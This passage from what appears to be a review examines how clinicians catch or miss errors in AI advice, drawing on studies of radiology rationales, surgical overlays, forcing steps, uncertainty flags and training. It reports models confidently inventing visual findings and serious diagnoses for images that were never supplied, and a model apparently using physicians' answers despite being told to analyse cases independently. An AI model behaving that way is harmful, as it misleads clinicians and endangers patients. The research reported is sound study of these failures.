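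In their exploratory comparison of different students, those who were relatively able but unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points from seeing the AI's reasons when it was wrong, the largest loss of any group. When the AI was right, weaker students who felt certain gained the most from reasons, 14.9 points. If clinicians behave the same way, reasons may do the most harm to the people best able to notice an error.

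### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

In the skin experiment, the written rationale could not show how the diagnosis was reached, because a different model made the diagnosis. The step-by-step answer about the woman with the eye tumour opens with the diagnosis and then lists the findings that supposedly led to it. Language models produce text in order, so reasons that come after the answer cannot have produced it. Yet a radiologist who reads a rationale naturally takes it as an account of how the model reached its diagnosis.

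Many newer models write their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer, but it is hard to tell from the text whether it does. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) observes that a rationale can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer. Doctors grading such a rationale would give it full marks. To find out whether it affected the answer, researchers have to alter the rationale and see whether the answer changes.

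*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes one way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. Researchers black out one step of the reasoning at a time and ask the medical question again. A step counts as causal if the answer changes without it, so a rationale with one causal step out of five has a "causal density" of 20%. Researchers also record whether each deletion turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. The test can understate the role of reasoning, because when two steps make the same point, deleting either one may leave the answer unchanged.

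Another way is to change the content of the reasoning. Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, did this with two medical models that answer questions about images, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. Each model first wrote out its reasoning about questions on X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. A second language model then altered one clinical detail, such as left to right or present to absent, and worked out what answer the altered reasoning implied. The original model then continued from the altered text as if it had written it.

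LLaVA-Med gave the answer implied by the written reasoning 73.5% of the time, and MedGemma 61.6%. The reasoning therefore usually influenced the answer, but in the remaining cases the models gave a different answer. Both models responded least to changes between left and right, so a rationale about the left lung is poor evidence that the answer depended on the left lung.

The result also depends on how the altered text is presented. When Bhowal and Mahanta supplied the same text as outside evidence, the rate at which LLaVA-Med followed it fell to 33.3%, while MedGemma's rate fell much less, to 55.9%.

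A high score here is only partly reassuring. The image never changed, so a model whose answer followed the altered text gave its written reasoning more weight than the scan. If such a model makes a false observation early on, the rest of its reasoning may be consistent with that error. A radiologist reading it would find no contradiction and would have to go back to the image to discover the mistake.

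Outside suggestions can also shape a model's explanations. Bhowal and Mahanta describe earlier work by Moll and colleagues, who added hints to questions about chest X-rays, such as a fake radiologist's opinion, and checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned using them. Text hints changed the explanations more than hints on the image did, and the quality of an explanation was a poor indicator of whether the answer was right.

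Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions that researchers commonly use in such evaluations, most did so 90–100% of the time.

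The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose images that did not exist, 200 times for each of five image types. It sometimes pointed out that there was no image or reported a normal result, but it diagnosed a disease more often overall. The diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph failed to upload in a clinic, a model that did this could return a frightening diagnosis with a full set of invented visual findings to support it.

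Four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six standard sets of questions about images when the images were removed, and the medical sets were among the easiest to answer without them. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only language model on a large collection of questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only clues in the wording. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

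When the researchers told a model that there was no image and asked it to guess, it did worse than when it behaved as though it had seen one. A detailed description of a scan doesn't prove that the model based it on the scan, although models that do receive an image may well use it, and newer ones may invent less.

This may not matter much for a finding that the radiologist can quickly verify, as Fok and Weld argue. An invented nodule should be easy to catch with the right scan on the screen. Errors are harder to catch when every statement in the rationale is true. The explanation for the woman with the eye tumour cites her blind eye, the mass causing her symptoms and the masses in her liver, all of which were already in the written description that GPT-4 received. A radiologist could confirm each of these points without learning whether the model had interpreted the images. Most of the same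 facts could also have been used to support a wrong diagnosis.

Reasoning doesn't reliably improve the answers either. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* that models often answered questions about medical images less accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly. They suspect that the models misperceive subtle signs at the start and that further reasoning compounds the mistake. GPT-4's improvement from 75% to 80% in the radiologists' experiment was a single case out of 20, so it is little evidence against this.

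In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) say they would prefer that people stop asking models to give users reasons. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like a thinking colleague, and that people who also believe it is cleverer than they are will let it decide for them. They add that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model, so the text they read is another step removed from whatever produced the answer.

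Lack and colleagues argue this without testing it, and they accept that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. Their advice looks sound for lay people and perhaps for students, who followed wrong advice more when it came with reasons. It is less clearly right for radiologists, who followed wrong diagnoses about as often with or without reasons. A hospital could also let a model reason before answering and show clinicians only the conclusion. Spitzer and colleagues did not test this. If they had shown some radiologists the step-by-step diagnoses with the reasoning removed, they could have measured how much of the 7.2 points came from reading it.

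## Surgical decisions: overlays during operations and advice before them

A surgeon often has only seconds to check an overlay against tissue that moves, bleeds and disappears behind instruments, whereas a radiologist who doubts a written rationale can go back to an unchanged scan. The overlay may also cover the tissue it marks. A surgeon who accepts a wrong outline may cut a bile duct or an artery before anyone notices the mistake.

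Small delays in the display also matter. *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI display for operations on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain, that ran 50–100 milliseconds behind the live video. If camera movement shifts tissue across the view at 10 mm per second, a 100-millisecond delay shows the tissue 1 mm from its current position. Health officials cited in TechSpot's *For the first time, AI guides surgeons through a brain tumor operation* (2026) say a 1 mm error in this part of the body can cause blindness, stroke or death. The display's outlines also became distorted when an instrument passed in front of the anatomy. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review of AI in keyhole gallbladder surgery, mentions reports of flickering when software drew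 boxes on the surgeon's view.

Overlays are hard to evaluate because serious injuries are rare. In gallbladder surgery, the great danger is cutting the main bile duct. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks* cites American rates of 0.15–0.3% for this injury. A trial would need about 31,000 patients to detect a fall from 0.3% to 0.15% by the usual statistical standards. Researchers therefore mostly study what surgeons recognise, draw or accept when viewing recorded operations.

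### What could count as a reason in the operating room

Coloured regions on a mammogram can explain a grade, but in surgery the coloured region is usually the advice itself. An outline labelled "sella", the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland, shows where the model locates the sella but not why. An explanation might identify the landmark the model relied on or give the reason a zone is unsafe to cut.

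The display in one trial comes close to showing such a reason. According to a trial record reproduced by Syfrah, surgeons removing gallbladders can use two AI models on a monitor in the operating room. GoNoGoNet colours safe areas green and unsafe areas red. DeepCVS assesses the "critical view of safety", three conditions that surgeons should meet before cutting anything: they have cleared the tissue around the ducts, separated the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and can see only two structures entering the gallbladder. If the display shows that the last condition is unmet, the surgeon knows to look for a third structure. But the models are separate, so an unmet condition does not show why GoNoGoNet coloured a particular area red.

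More often, developers add a confidence figure. Strictly speaking this is not an explanation, because it gives the strength of a prediction without its basis. Surgeons seem to prefer it anyway. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a still image from a pituitary operation with five kinds of added information:

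| Display | What it showed | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty map | Shading for the model's certainty at each point | 4.18 |
| Certainty score | One percentage for each structure | 4.08 |
| Scene similarity score | How closely the view matched the training images | 3.80 |
| Similar images | The two closest training images | 3.68 |
| Heatmap | The regions most important to the model | 3.62 |

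The surgeons also ranked the displays against a plain outline with no added information, and neither the heatmap nor the similar images ranked significantly higher. One surgeon complained that the heatmap concentrated on the most obvious boundaries rather than the areas between structures, where the danger is greatest. However, the researchers had drawn all five displays by hand with invented values, so this criticism applies to an illustration, not to a real model's output.

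Surgeons were also unsure how to act on a percentage. "Is 75% certain good enough to allow you to drill next to carotid?" one asked, referring to the large arteries on either side of the sella. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability with two decimal places can look more certain than the data justify.

A single percentage can also hide uncertainty in a critical part of the outline. The system in the London pituitary operations calculated its score by averaging the model's probabilities over the whole outlined area. Suppose the model gives a probability of 97% for nine-tenths of the area and 50% for the tenth beside the artery. The average is about 92%, so the surgeon sees a reassuring number even though the model's output is close to chance where an error would be dangerous. A certainty map would show the uncertainty beside the artery, but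 several surgeons found the map too cluttered for live surgery.

Neither display protects against errors the model makes with high confidence. Khan and colleagues point out in the survey that scores of this type indicate how ambiguous a scene is for the model, not how familiar it is. Anatomy changed by earlier operations might look nothing like the training videos and still get a high score.

The survey measured preferences, and its introduction describes the effect of such displays on surgeons' decisions as unknown. The closest thing to a randomised test is an online experiment by Hudson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery*. Seventy clinicians with experience of pituitary surgery received either a basic AI that outlined the sella or an enhanced version, and 64 finished. The enhanced version added a description of the model, its earlier publications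 and labels showing how reliable each outline was. Participants marked the sella on six video clips, first alone and then with the AI available. The AI's accuracy fell with each clip except the last.

When the AI was at its best, median trust was 5.0 out of 7 in both groups. When it was at its worst, trust fell to 3.0 with the enhanced version and 3.67 with the basic one, so the labels made people warier of bad outlines. But trust also remained lower with the enhanced version on the last clip, after recovering by about the same amount in both groups.

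The two groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they marked the sella on the best or worst clips. When the AI was inaccurate, accuracy varied much less among users of the enhanced version, which might mean that the labels kept some people from making large errors by following the AI. But the enhanced group received the labels and the background information together, so the experiment cannot show which had an effect, and neither explained why the AI drew a particular outline.

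The remaining evidence on explanations in surgery is even thinner. *A surgical approach to building impactful artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary, compares two studies of AI for surgical video and attributes their different outcomes partly to explainability. The users' expertise also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined AI that rates a surgeon's skill and highlights the moments of video behind the rating. The highlights often matched those that human experts chose, but less reliably for some groups of surgeons than for others. The study tested the plausibility of explanations in a training tool and didn't examine decisions about where to cut.

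### How surgeons respond to wrong and missing outlines

The most direct test of whether surgeons catch errors would count how often they accept an outline known to be wrong. Experiments with recorded operations usually measure something slightly different, such as how surgeons rate an overlay or where they would cut after seeing one.

Errors could be easier to catch in a recording than in a real operation, because the surgeon has no bleeding to control and no patient at risk. They could also be harder to catch, because the surgeon can't move the camera, pull the tissue aside or look at a duct from behind, which are the normal ways to identify it. These experiments can therefore show that an overlay changes surgeons' judgements, but not how often it would mislead them in an operation.

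Less experienced surgeons may be less critical of AI overlays. In *Do segmentation metrics reflect clinical reality?* (2025), a study from Utrecht, 26 surgeons judged AI overlays on 12 video clips of robot-assisted operations to remove the oesophagus. Novices tended to rate the overlays more leniently, and their ratings corresponded less closely to measured accuracy. Surgeons also noticed invented structures and unstable outlines that the standard accuracy measures often missed. The study collected ratings of clips, not decisions made during surgery, but surgeons who do not see that an outline is wrong have little reason to override it.

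Trainees also have the most to gain. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, a pilot study, trainees without AI correctly identified the surface of the gallbladder 62% of the time, although they were five or six years past medical school and had typically taken part in more than 60 such operations. Those who used the AI identified it more precisely and chose safer places to start cutting. The pattern was similar among radiology residents. AI helped them find real aneurysms but also led them to accept false ones.

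Other experiments compare surgeons' judgements before and after they see an overlay. In *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, an overlay of landmarks changed 27% of judgements, and about 70% of those changes were towards a safer choice. The other changes deserve more attention than they usually get, because they may include good judgements that the overlay made worse.

*Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy* used a similar method for stomach surgery. Participants watched a short video and drew the line where they would cut, then watched the same scene with the AI overlay and drew it again. Three expert surgeons, who did not know which lines were drawn with the overlay, scored each line from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). The main outcome was the share of lines that scored 1 or 2, a sensible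 choice because it measures dangerous decisions instead of average quality. But participants always saw the AI version second, so seeing the scene twice may explain some of the improvement.

Overlays could also help surgeons notice an injury that has already happened. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch recordings of real injuries with or without an AI overlay. In one video, the recognition rate was 6.7 percentage points higher with the overlay, but the confidence interval ran from 7.4 points lower to 20.8 points higher.

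Surgeons without a certificate of endoscopic skill recognised the injury in that video more often with the overlay. Among certified surgeons, 70.4% recognised it with the overlay and 84.6% without it. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the overlay may have drawn experts' eyes away from where they would normally have looked, much as marks on a mammogram can draw attention from the rest of the breast. The overlay did not increase false reports of injury. In a real operation, however, stopping to look again is often good practice, even if the suspicion turns out to be false.

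### The pituitary operations in London

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery used live AI video analysis to help them remove an 11 mm pituitary tumour from a 48-year-old man. TechSpot reported that the system flagged nerves and blood vessels as the team worked, and that the patient's sight improved. The charity brainstrust cautioned that one case cannot show that the AI caused the good outcome.

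The first patient in the trial report by Khan and colleagues was also a 48-year-old man, so this is probably the same operation. If so, the software at that stage outlined only the sella, where the surgeon wants to cut, and not the blood vessels. It wrongly placed part of that outline over a carotid artery, which the report describes as marking a "no-go" region as a "go-zone".

The surgical team had several protections against such an error. The main screen showed the normal video, and the AI's outlines appeared on a second monitor. The display was off until someone pressed a foot pedal, and a second pedal added the confidence percentage. The team used the AI only to orient themselves just before they opened the bone and the membrane beneath it. At that point, surgeons also routinely use image guidance, which shows an instrument's position on the patient's scan, and a Doppler probe, which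 detects flowing blood.

These tools can expose a wrong outline without any explanation from the AI. If the outline is labeled "sella" and the probe detects a large artery underneath, the outline is wrong, whatever the model based it on. A Doppler signal is also independent of the video, whereas a heatmap or confidence score comes from the same model that made the mistake.

The team added outlines of the carotid arteries for later operations. In earlier tests on video from 13 patients, the model had performed very differently on the two structures:

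| | Sella | Carotid arteries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the structure that the model outlined | 88.0% | 13.6% |
| Share of the outlined area that was correct | 84.7% | 54.3% |

On these figures, the model left about 86% of the visible carotid area unmarked. A surgeon who assumed unmarked tissue was safe would have made the same error of omission as a radiologist who trusts an unmarked mammogram. The researchers retrained the model between operations, and its carotid outlines improved unevenly. They rated the outlines satisfactory in one patient and only partly correct in the next, who had already had two operations through the nose.

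Eight patients joined the trial. The system failed to start in two operations on the same day and worked in the other six. The researchers saw no significant distraction of the surgeon and no complications that they attributed to the AI. Blinded assessors gave the surgeons' technique an average of 27.2 out of 30, compared with 28.6 in earlier operations, and the researchers did not consider the difference meaningful. Six operations are too few to establish safety, because even if the true complication rate were 39%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no complications.

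All the operations took place under one senior surgeon at one hospital, and the team introduced the system as a training and educational tool, not as a basis for decisions. The researchers focused more on the AI's errors than on whether it changed what the surgeons did. The trial therefore shows that a careful team can use a fallible display without letting it determine how they operate. It provides little evidence about a tired surgeon who has used the display for a year and no longer uses the Doppler probe every time.

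### Advice before the operation

Surgeons have more time before an operation and can compare the AI's advice with scans. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such uses. In a study by Chen and colleagues, ten chest surgeons planned 140 lung operations with and without AI that built a three-dimensional model from the CT scan. With the AI, they made 41% fewer errors in identifying unusual anatomy and took 25% less time. In a study by Geng and colleagues, surgeons removing a segment of lung carried out the planned operation in 97.3% of cases with the AI models and 80.0% with ordinary CT images. Patients' outcomes were otherwise largely similar.

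A surgeon who doubts a vessel in a three-dimensional model can check it against the original scan. Advice about whether and how to operate is harder to check. Leon and colleagues wrote 15 complex heart surgery scenarios and had surgeons rate the answers of five language models. Leivaditis and colleagues report that the models scored 0.920 out of 1 for understanding the scenario but only 0.507 for patient safety and 0.549 for avoiding invented content. An unsafe recommendation is likely to sound convincing when it follows an accurate summary of the case.

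The surgeons then saw answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of all ratings from favourable to unfavourable, and 2.59% in the other direction. In the five most heavily weighted areas, 10.16% went from favourable to unfavourable. Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons were too ready to accept reasoning that was plausible but wrong.

The three-to-one imbalance supports this, with some reservations. The surgeons were grading answers, not treating patients, and some may have changed their ratings simply to agree with the experts. The experiment also didn't test recommendations without their reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning made the surgeons more accepting. It does suggest that seniority offers little protection against faulty answers when a surgeon has nothing independent to compare them with. Once the surgeons had the experts' answers,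 they noticed faults they had missed.

Leivaditis and colleagues also describe a study of knee ligament injuries by Wang and colleagues, in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians from 87.2% to 96.4%. This reduced errors from about 13 per 100 cases to fewer than four. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the remaining errors, or between one and two per 100 cases. Wang and colleagues estimated that hiding the outputs most likely to mislead could reduce automation bias by 41.7%. Withholding doubtful advice would spare clinicians from having to recognise it, but only if the software can predict which advice will mislead them.

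### Risks that come from the surgeon

In June 2026, the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) published a white paper on these risks, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, by Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues. It traces harm to the AI system, the surgeon who uses it, and the hospital that installs it. Surgeons can contribute through automation bias, which radiologists also show, and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice whatever supports a conclusion they have already reached.

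Confirmation bias is a particular problem in gallbladder surgery. The white paper cites a 2003 report by Way and colleagues, which traced bile duct injuries to surgeons misperceiving what they saw. In one of the white paper's hypothetical examples, a surgeon who has misjudged the anatomy dismisses a correct warning from the AI and cuts the main bile duct. This is under-reliance, in the terms used for radiologists, and an experiment that counted only how often surgeons accepted wrong overlays would not detect it.

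An explanation could help a surgeon catch a mistake or could reinforce it. A message that a third structure enters the gallbladder gives the surgeon something specific to look for, and might correct a mistaken impression when a red patch would not. But a surgeon who is already convinced may pick out the one part of the explanation that fits what they believe. No surgical experiment described here has tested either possibility.

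Hashimoto and colleagues list opacity as a risk of the AI system itself, since a surgeon who cannot see the reasoning behind a recommendation has difficulty judging whether to use it. They do not expect explanations to solve this, because surgeons cannot fully question the reasoning of many models. They argue that surgeons therefore need certified training in where a system fails, how well it performs and when to use it. Surgeons using the London display, for example, would learn that it often missed the carotid arteries, which is more useful to know while drilling than what a heatmap of the sella shows.

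The white paper's surgical examples illustrate what could go wrong but don't show how often it has. Evidence from ordinary practice will probably take time to accumulate. In *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026) found that surgeons consider AI guidance on anatomy useful but that few use it routinely.

For the near future, *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* favours uses in which an imperfect prediction does not lead to an irreversible act. For example, the AI could find the segment of a recorded operation that shows whether the surgeon achieved the critical view of safety. A person still has to confirm that it chose the right segment, but can do so after the operation, with the video paused.

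## Other ways to catch errors: reading order, uncertainty, training and trials

The pituitary surgeons in London could detect a wrong outline with a Doppler probe, regardless of what the AI had based it on. A radiologist reading a mammogram seldom has such an instrument. Hospitals can still change when clinicians see the AI's advice, install software that flags uncertain outputs, or train the people who use the AI. Some critics of explanations would rather put the effort into clinical trials.

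### Deciding before the advice appears

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes people think it through. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), such steps began in fields like medicine and aviation, with checklists and "diagnostic time-outs". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted them to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021).

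The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a swap. For a quarter of the meals, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, an error participants could find by comparing the list with the photograph.

Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or answer first and then decide whether to change their answer.

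| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. They also left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so accuracy must have fallen when the advice was right, from about 72% to 67% on these figures. The three steps did not differ significantly. Adding the AI's confidence to the explanation, without a forcing step, made no significant difference.

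Every version of the AI came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the steps made people read the explanation or look more closely at the meal.

Participants found the systems with forcing steps more complex, and participants who liked and trusted a system less did better when its advice was wrong. Busy clinicians might well switch off a step that annoys them. A 30-second wait on each of 100 mammograms adds 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, unless the radiologist reads the image during the wait.

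Radiologists can record their findings before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it.

Those who committed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that experts are least likely to dispute, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others, and 94% accurate when it was right, compared with 96%. These differences are small and uncertain. If they are accurate, committing first would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than about two-thirds of the time.

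Radiologists who committed to an answer first were not measurably slower (an average of 191 seconds per image, against 189 for the others), but speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a moderate delay. Those who committed first also rated the AI as less useful.

In a newer trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American physicians received written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 82% for those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding participants who did not follow the procedure.

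This is weak evidence against committing to an answer before seeing the AI's as a way to catch errors. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI scored 87% on its own, so following it usually helped.

The trial exposed a problem specific to language models. Physicians who answered before using the system pasted their answers into it along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it had used them anyway. If the model's analysis is influenced by the physician's answer, it is less likely to reveal the physician's mistakes. A hospital could avoid this by having the model write its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

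### Why people still revise a correct first answer

If clinicians read an image before seeing the AI's advice, the advice can't influence where they look during that first reading. They can still treat it as evidence once it appears.

Suppose a radiologist is right on 85% of yes-or-no cases and an AI on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 22% of cases, and the AI will be right in 61% of those disagreements. A radiologist who knew only this should switch to the AI's answer every time, which would mean abandoning a correct answer in 39% of the disagreements. To do better, the radiologist needs some way to judge who is right in a given disagreement, and answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't provide one.

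In the Milan experiment, radiologists switched from a correct first answer to a wrong suggested category almost as often as they followed a wrong category shown before they answered. In an experiment that Rosbach and colleagues cite, general practitioners who estimated cancer risk before seeing an AI's estimate moved a little over halfway towards it. In experiments on advice in general, people move only about 30% of the way.

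The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, changed their minds on only about 5% of the findings where they had disagreed with the AI. Rarely revising preserves wrong answers as well as correct ones, and this AI was more accurate than they were. Everett's physicians were much more willing to revise. This mostly helped them, raising their scores for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowering them in 12. The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. The veterinarians saw a red triangle and a percentage beside a finding, while the physicians received a written comparison of their own reasoning with the AI's.

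Clinicians who read an image correctly despite wrong AI advice may still follow that advice when deciding what to do for the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested breast imaging residents with misleading estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed their recommendation for the patient to follow the wrong estimate. For example, a resident could assign a mass to category 4 and still recommend follow-up in six months. If an experiment recorded only the category, this case would count as a caught error.

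Screening programmes can reduce the pressure on individual readers by keeping the human and AI readings separate and asking another person to settle disagreements. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (2026), a study of eye photographs, points out that arbitration cannot correct an AI's error if the human readers make the same one, such as overlooking the same faint lesion, because there is then no disagreement to settle.

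### Software that marks its own doubtful outputs

An uncertainty flag tells clinicians which outputs to distrust without telling them why. One common measure is entropy:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability of cancer. The entropy, H, is 1 when p is 50% and falls towards 0 as p approaches 0% or 100%. H is 0.47 when p is 90% and 0.08 when p is 99%. Developers often average p over several versions of a model. If half of the versions give 10% and half give 90%, the average is 50% and H is 1, although each version alone gives a fairly confident prediction. An output counts as uncertain if its entropy is above a chosen threshold.

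Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center applied this idea to more than 40,000 past screening examinations. In their scheme, the AI decides alone when it is certain, and radiologists read the rest. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the scheme would have cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection.

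Two of the cancers, both of which the AI would have missed, show that such a flag can send some of the AI's errors to radiologists but not others. Healthcare in Europe reports that the AI's uncertainty was 0.98 for one woman, so radiologists would have read her mammogram. The other woman, a 52-year-old, had an early cancer that showed up as calcifications. Her uncertainty score was 0.57, which counted as certain, so no radiologist would have read her mammogram under the new scheme. AuntMinnie reports that one of the two radiologists who originally read it graded it 1 and the other graded it 4, so she was recalled only because the second radiologist disagreed with the first.

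According to AJMC, Verboom and colleagues suggest letting the AI decide alone only on examinations that it rates as low in suspicion with high certainty. Radiologists would then review examinations that the AI confidently but wrongly flags, but not those in which it confidently misses an abnormality.

No radiologist saw a flag in that research, because the investigators only replayed old data. Manisha Bahl of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues presented a system meant for readers at the RSNA conference that ended on 3 December 2026. It sorts the AI's outputs into a zone of reliable positives, a zone of reliable negatives, and an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, gives these results:

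| | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reading | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with three zones | 95% (93% in the article's summary) | 94.6% |

The comparison with unassisted reading and Bahl's call for "larger reader studies" suggest that the investigators tested the system with readers, probably only a few. Hall doesn't say how many readers or cases there were, or whether the 95% includes cancers in the uncertain zone. If it excludes them, some of the gain would come from setting the hardest cases aside.

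The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who have no cancer. Here a third of the women whom unassisted readers cleared had cancer, so cancers probably made up about half of the set. In ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer, the same readers would be right about well over 99% of the women they cleared. We can therefore infer little about screening from the rise from 66.4% to 94.6%. Specificity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly from those of unassisted reading.

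The figures above don't separately show how readers respond when a wrong output falls in a "reliable" zone, which matters most for catching errors. The label would give readers an extra reason to accept the output.

A hospital can also replace the radiologist's judgement about uncertain cases with a fixed rule. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026) tested a rule that counted an uncertain case as positive if either the radiologist or the AI called it positive. This prevents radiologists from dismissing a cancer that they or the AI flagged. Sensitivity rose from 54.8% without AI to 83.9%, and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%. The rule can only add positive calls, so the increase in specificity must have come from the AI's help elsewhere.

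Another approach is to have other AI models check the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average of three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

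That is one of the few randomised results in which an addition to the screen helped physicians who faced planted errors. But planted errors may be easy for other models to spot. Language models learn from much of the same text and probably share many of their natural mistakes, and the light would be green when the models made the same mistake. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

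### Training and feedback

All 72 of those physicians had been trained in AI, as had the 44 Pakistani physicians in an earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. In mid-2025 they diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the investigators had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

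Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. AI use was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group used it.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented some harm, but it clearly didn't prevent all of it. A general course also can't teach physicians where a particular system tends to fail, which Hashimoto and colleagues want surgeons to learn.

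Readers in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) began by working through 100 mammograms that showed the AI's decision beside the true answer and the location of any cancer. This is much closer to what Hashimoto and colleagues recommend. But with an AI that is right 90% of the time, 100 cases contain only about ten errors to learn from. Every reader had the same preparation, so the study can't show whether it helped.

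Physicians might learn a system's faults from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

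The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
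| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong. A physician who gives a working drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to judge how these patients would do without it. The ratings for these patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. Perhaps the physicians mostly counted recoveries after treatment without subtracting those that would have happened anyway.

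With the working drug, each physician treated about ten fewer of the "low sensitivity" patients, and about five of those ten failed to recover as a result. Physicians who thought the AI was more reliable were no more influenced by its labels than the others.

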